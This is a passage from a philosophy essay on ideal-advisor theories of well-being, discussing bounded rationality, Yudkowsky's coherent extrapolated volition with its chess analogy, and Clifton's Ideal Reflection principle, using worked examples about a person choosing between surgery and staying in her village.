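One objection is that people need only the lower part of this ranking. Sen made a similar point about justice, observing that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr answers that the lower part depends largely on convention. For example, we excuse people for bad memories but not for prejudice, although both are common and can be reduced with effort. She thinks only the standard for an unlimited believer avoids such arbitrary distinctions. She also accepts that the second-best way to think may not be the one most similar to the best.

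In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) argues that human limits belong in any account of what is rational for humans. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. He thinks the same is true of mental effort. He also thinks a theory that allows for limits need not depend on convention, since it could rank ways of thinking by how accurate the resulting beliefs are. Sometimes a simple rule predicts better than a complicated one that uses all the evidence, because the complicated rule also fits accidents in the data. For example, someone who visits a village five times and sees rain on every Tuesday visit is better off ignoring the pattern.

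Carr and Thorstad can both appeal to truth as the aim of belief, so researchers can discover that a simple rule beats a complicated one by comparing their predictions with what happens. An evaluator's verdicts also have an independent target on the tracking reading, though it is much harder to observe than rain. The constitutive reading leaves no target except the verdict itself, which is what A was trying to predict.

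### Asking a machine to work it out

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an advanced AI might do the predicting. He was considering what goals to give an AI much more intelligent than its makers, and he distrusted any list of wishes that humans might write, because they could leave out something important or ask for something they would regret. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and take guidance from the result. In a passage that crazy88 and a co-author quote, he describes this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. The proposal also imagines people having grown up together for longer, and relies on the wishes that would then converge.

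In a comment on their essay, Yudkowsky uses the glass of bleach to explain how this might work for a single person. The AI watches her and builds an accurate model of her decisions, which predicts that she will drink the bleach. The AI then separates what she wants from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The corrected model predicts that she would ask for water.

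crazy88 and the co-author stress that this is a method for finding out what people value, so unlike a definition of value it can afford some errors. They therefore think an extrapolation might escape some of Sobel's objections, for instance by using a parliament of a person's possible selves, even if those objections would defeat the same procedure as a definition.

The distinction helps, but a method can err only if something else determines the right answer. If A benefits from having her actual desires satisfied over her life, a theorist could use the extrapolation to estimate which life would satisfy them best, and the estimate could be mostly right. If A's extrapolated wishes are instead what make a life good for her, a procedure for estimating those wishes can still be wrong about them, but a theorist has to define the wishes exactly.

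The tolerable amount of error also depends on how people use the method. If A moves house on bad advice, she can move again. In the version that crazy88 and the co-author attribute to Tarleton, the AI extrapolates once and acts on the result, which could set the goals of a far more powerful AI. A small mistake at that stage might be very hard to undo. The method can also do harm while it runs, because a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might be someone who matters morally. Yudkowsky says the AI's models should therefore be abstract.

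### A definition that a computer can use

Yudkowsky uses the example of writing a chess program to explain why he wants an exact procedure. A philosophy student tells the programmer to make the program choose "good moves", meaning moves that are wise, well informed and won't later turn out to be bad. This is true but doesn't help the programmer, who needs a test that a computer can apply to a position to tell whether someone has won. The program can then work backwards from that test: a move is winning if it wins immediately, or if the program has a winning move after every possible reply. With enough computing power, the program could apply this definition to every possible continuation and play perfectly.

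No computer can search the whole game of chess, but the definition still makes approximation possible. A programmer can have the program search a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning from there. She can also test a change by having the new version play the old one and counting the wins. This test matters because seeing slightly further can mislead in chess too. A program that searches one move ahead may find that its queen can take a pawn but miss the reply that captures the queen. The mistake soon shows up in the program's results.

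Full-information theories describe a good verdict but give no test for recognising one. Yudkowsky likes these theories because he thinks they could be turned into an exact procedure, in which a computer would add knowledge to a model of someone's decisions and simulate the person thinking for longer. But he admits that getting a consistent set of wishes out of an accurate model of a human "isn't a trivial problem", and he suspects that these two steps won't be enough.

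One reason is that different combinations of wants and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Suppose A turns down a place at medical school and stays in the village, which is worth 5 points to her. Becoming a surgeon would be worth more or less than this, and failing to qualify would be worth nothing. Here are two explanations of her choice:

| Explanation | Value to A of being a surgeon | Chance of success, in her view | Expected value, in her view | Expected value if the true chance is 90% |
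|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lacks confidence | 9 | 20% | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| She isn't interested | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both models correctly predict that she will stay. When the AI replaces her beliefs with the true chance of success, the first model implies that she should become a surgeon and the second that she should stay in the village. The AI could learn more by asking A how likely she thinks she is to qualify. But people sometimes misreport their beliefs. To decide when A is doing so, the AI needs assumptions about how her beliefs, wants and mistakes are related, and her behaviour alone may not supply those assumptions.

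A deeper difference from chess is that its rules settle what counts as winning, so a programmer who used another test would be programming another game. A theorist can invent a computable test of a good life, such as the number of times a person smiles, and a powerful computer could approximate it extremely well, but the result would be no better than the test. People disagree about which test is right, and the effects of order and procedure described earlier mean that even reasonable ways of defining "fully informed" precisely could recommend different lives.

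Some tests can rule out terrible procedures. Any procedure that has A drink the bleach or spend her life in pointless pain is faulty. A chess programmer similarly knows that it is usually bad to lose a queen for nothing. But these tests don't help with choices like A's between the village and surgery.

### Estimating the ideal agent's estimate

A person can sometimes use an ideal agent's opinion without knowing what it is. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, notes that effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money, often talk about "the" expected value of a project. An expected value is an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. On the usual view, those probabilities are someone's own degrees of confidence. Clifton suggests that "the" expected value is the one an ideal agent would assign if it had our evidence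 but could reason much better than we can.

Clifton doubts that we should try to approximate the ideal agent, since it is unclear what closeness means, why it matters, or how we could tell that we were getting closer. The principle Clifton calls Ideal Reflection instead requires us to expect one option to turn out better than another if and only if we expect the ideal agent's estimate for the first to be higher.

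In Lipman's example, a box holds $200 unless a distant digit of the square root of 2 is a 1. An ideal agent would know the digit and value the box at either $0 or $200. Someone who can't work out the digit, and thinks each possibility equally likely, should average these valuations by their probabilities, which gives 0.9 × $200 = $180. She should therefore take the box instead of $100, although she doesn't know whether the ideal agent would.

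The principle can also recommend an option that the ideal agent probably wouldn't choose. Suppose A is sure that the ideal agent would score the village at 5.5. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it would give surgery a 6 and a 40% chance that it would give surgery a 1. Her expectation for surgery is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, so she should stay in the village. The ideal agent would probably choose surgery, but if A chose it, she would gain only half a point if the score were 6 and lose 4.5 if it were 1.

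Clifton's ideal agent has the same evidence as we do, so it faces Daoust's problem when part of A's evidence is that she reasons badly. The natural fix is to present A's record of mistakes to the agent as facts about her, not about the agent. It could then estimate how a pension would turn out both if she chose it alone and if she hired an adviser.

Clifton's main worry is that "the ideal agent" may not refer to a single agent. Someone has to specify how the agent would reflect on hard questions, and Clifton cites Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no uniquely correct way to do this. An ideal agent might also consider possibilities that humans have never conceived of, in terms we wouldn't understand. Clifton suspects that people who took this seriously would become far less certain which projects do good, and might often have no basis for expecting one option to be better than another.

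Ignorance doesn't always prevent A from estimating what the ideal agent would prefer. If she thinks the considerations she has missed are as likely to favour surgery as the village, and by as much, her estimate stays the same. But if she can't assign them probabilities at all, and can say only that the ideal agent would score surgery somewhere between 2 and 9, she can't tell whether to expect a score above or below the village's 5.5.

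In a reply to Clifton's post in December 2025, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that the principle doesn't tell anyone what to value, and doesn't guarantee that a person can rank the possible outcomes. Anyone who applies it has to get their values and a way to rank outcomes from elsewhere. Clifton states the principle for quantities such as total welfare, which an ideal agent can estimate only after someone has defined them. A therefore has to decide what makes a life good for her before she asks how good the ideal agent would expect each life to be.
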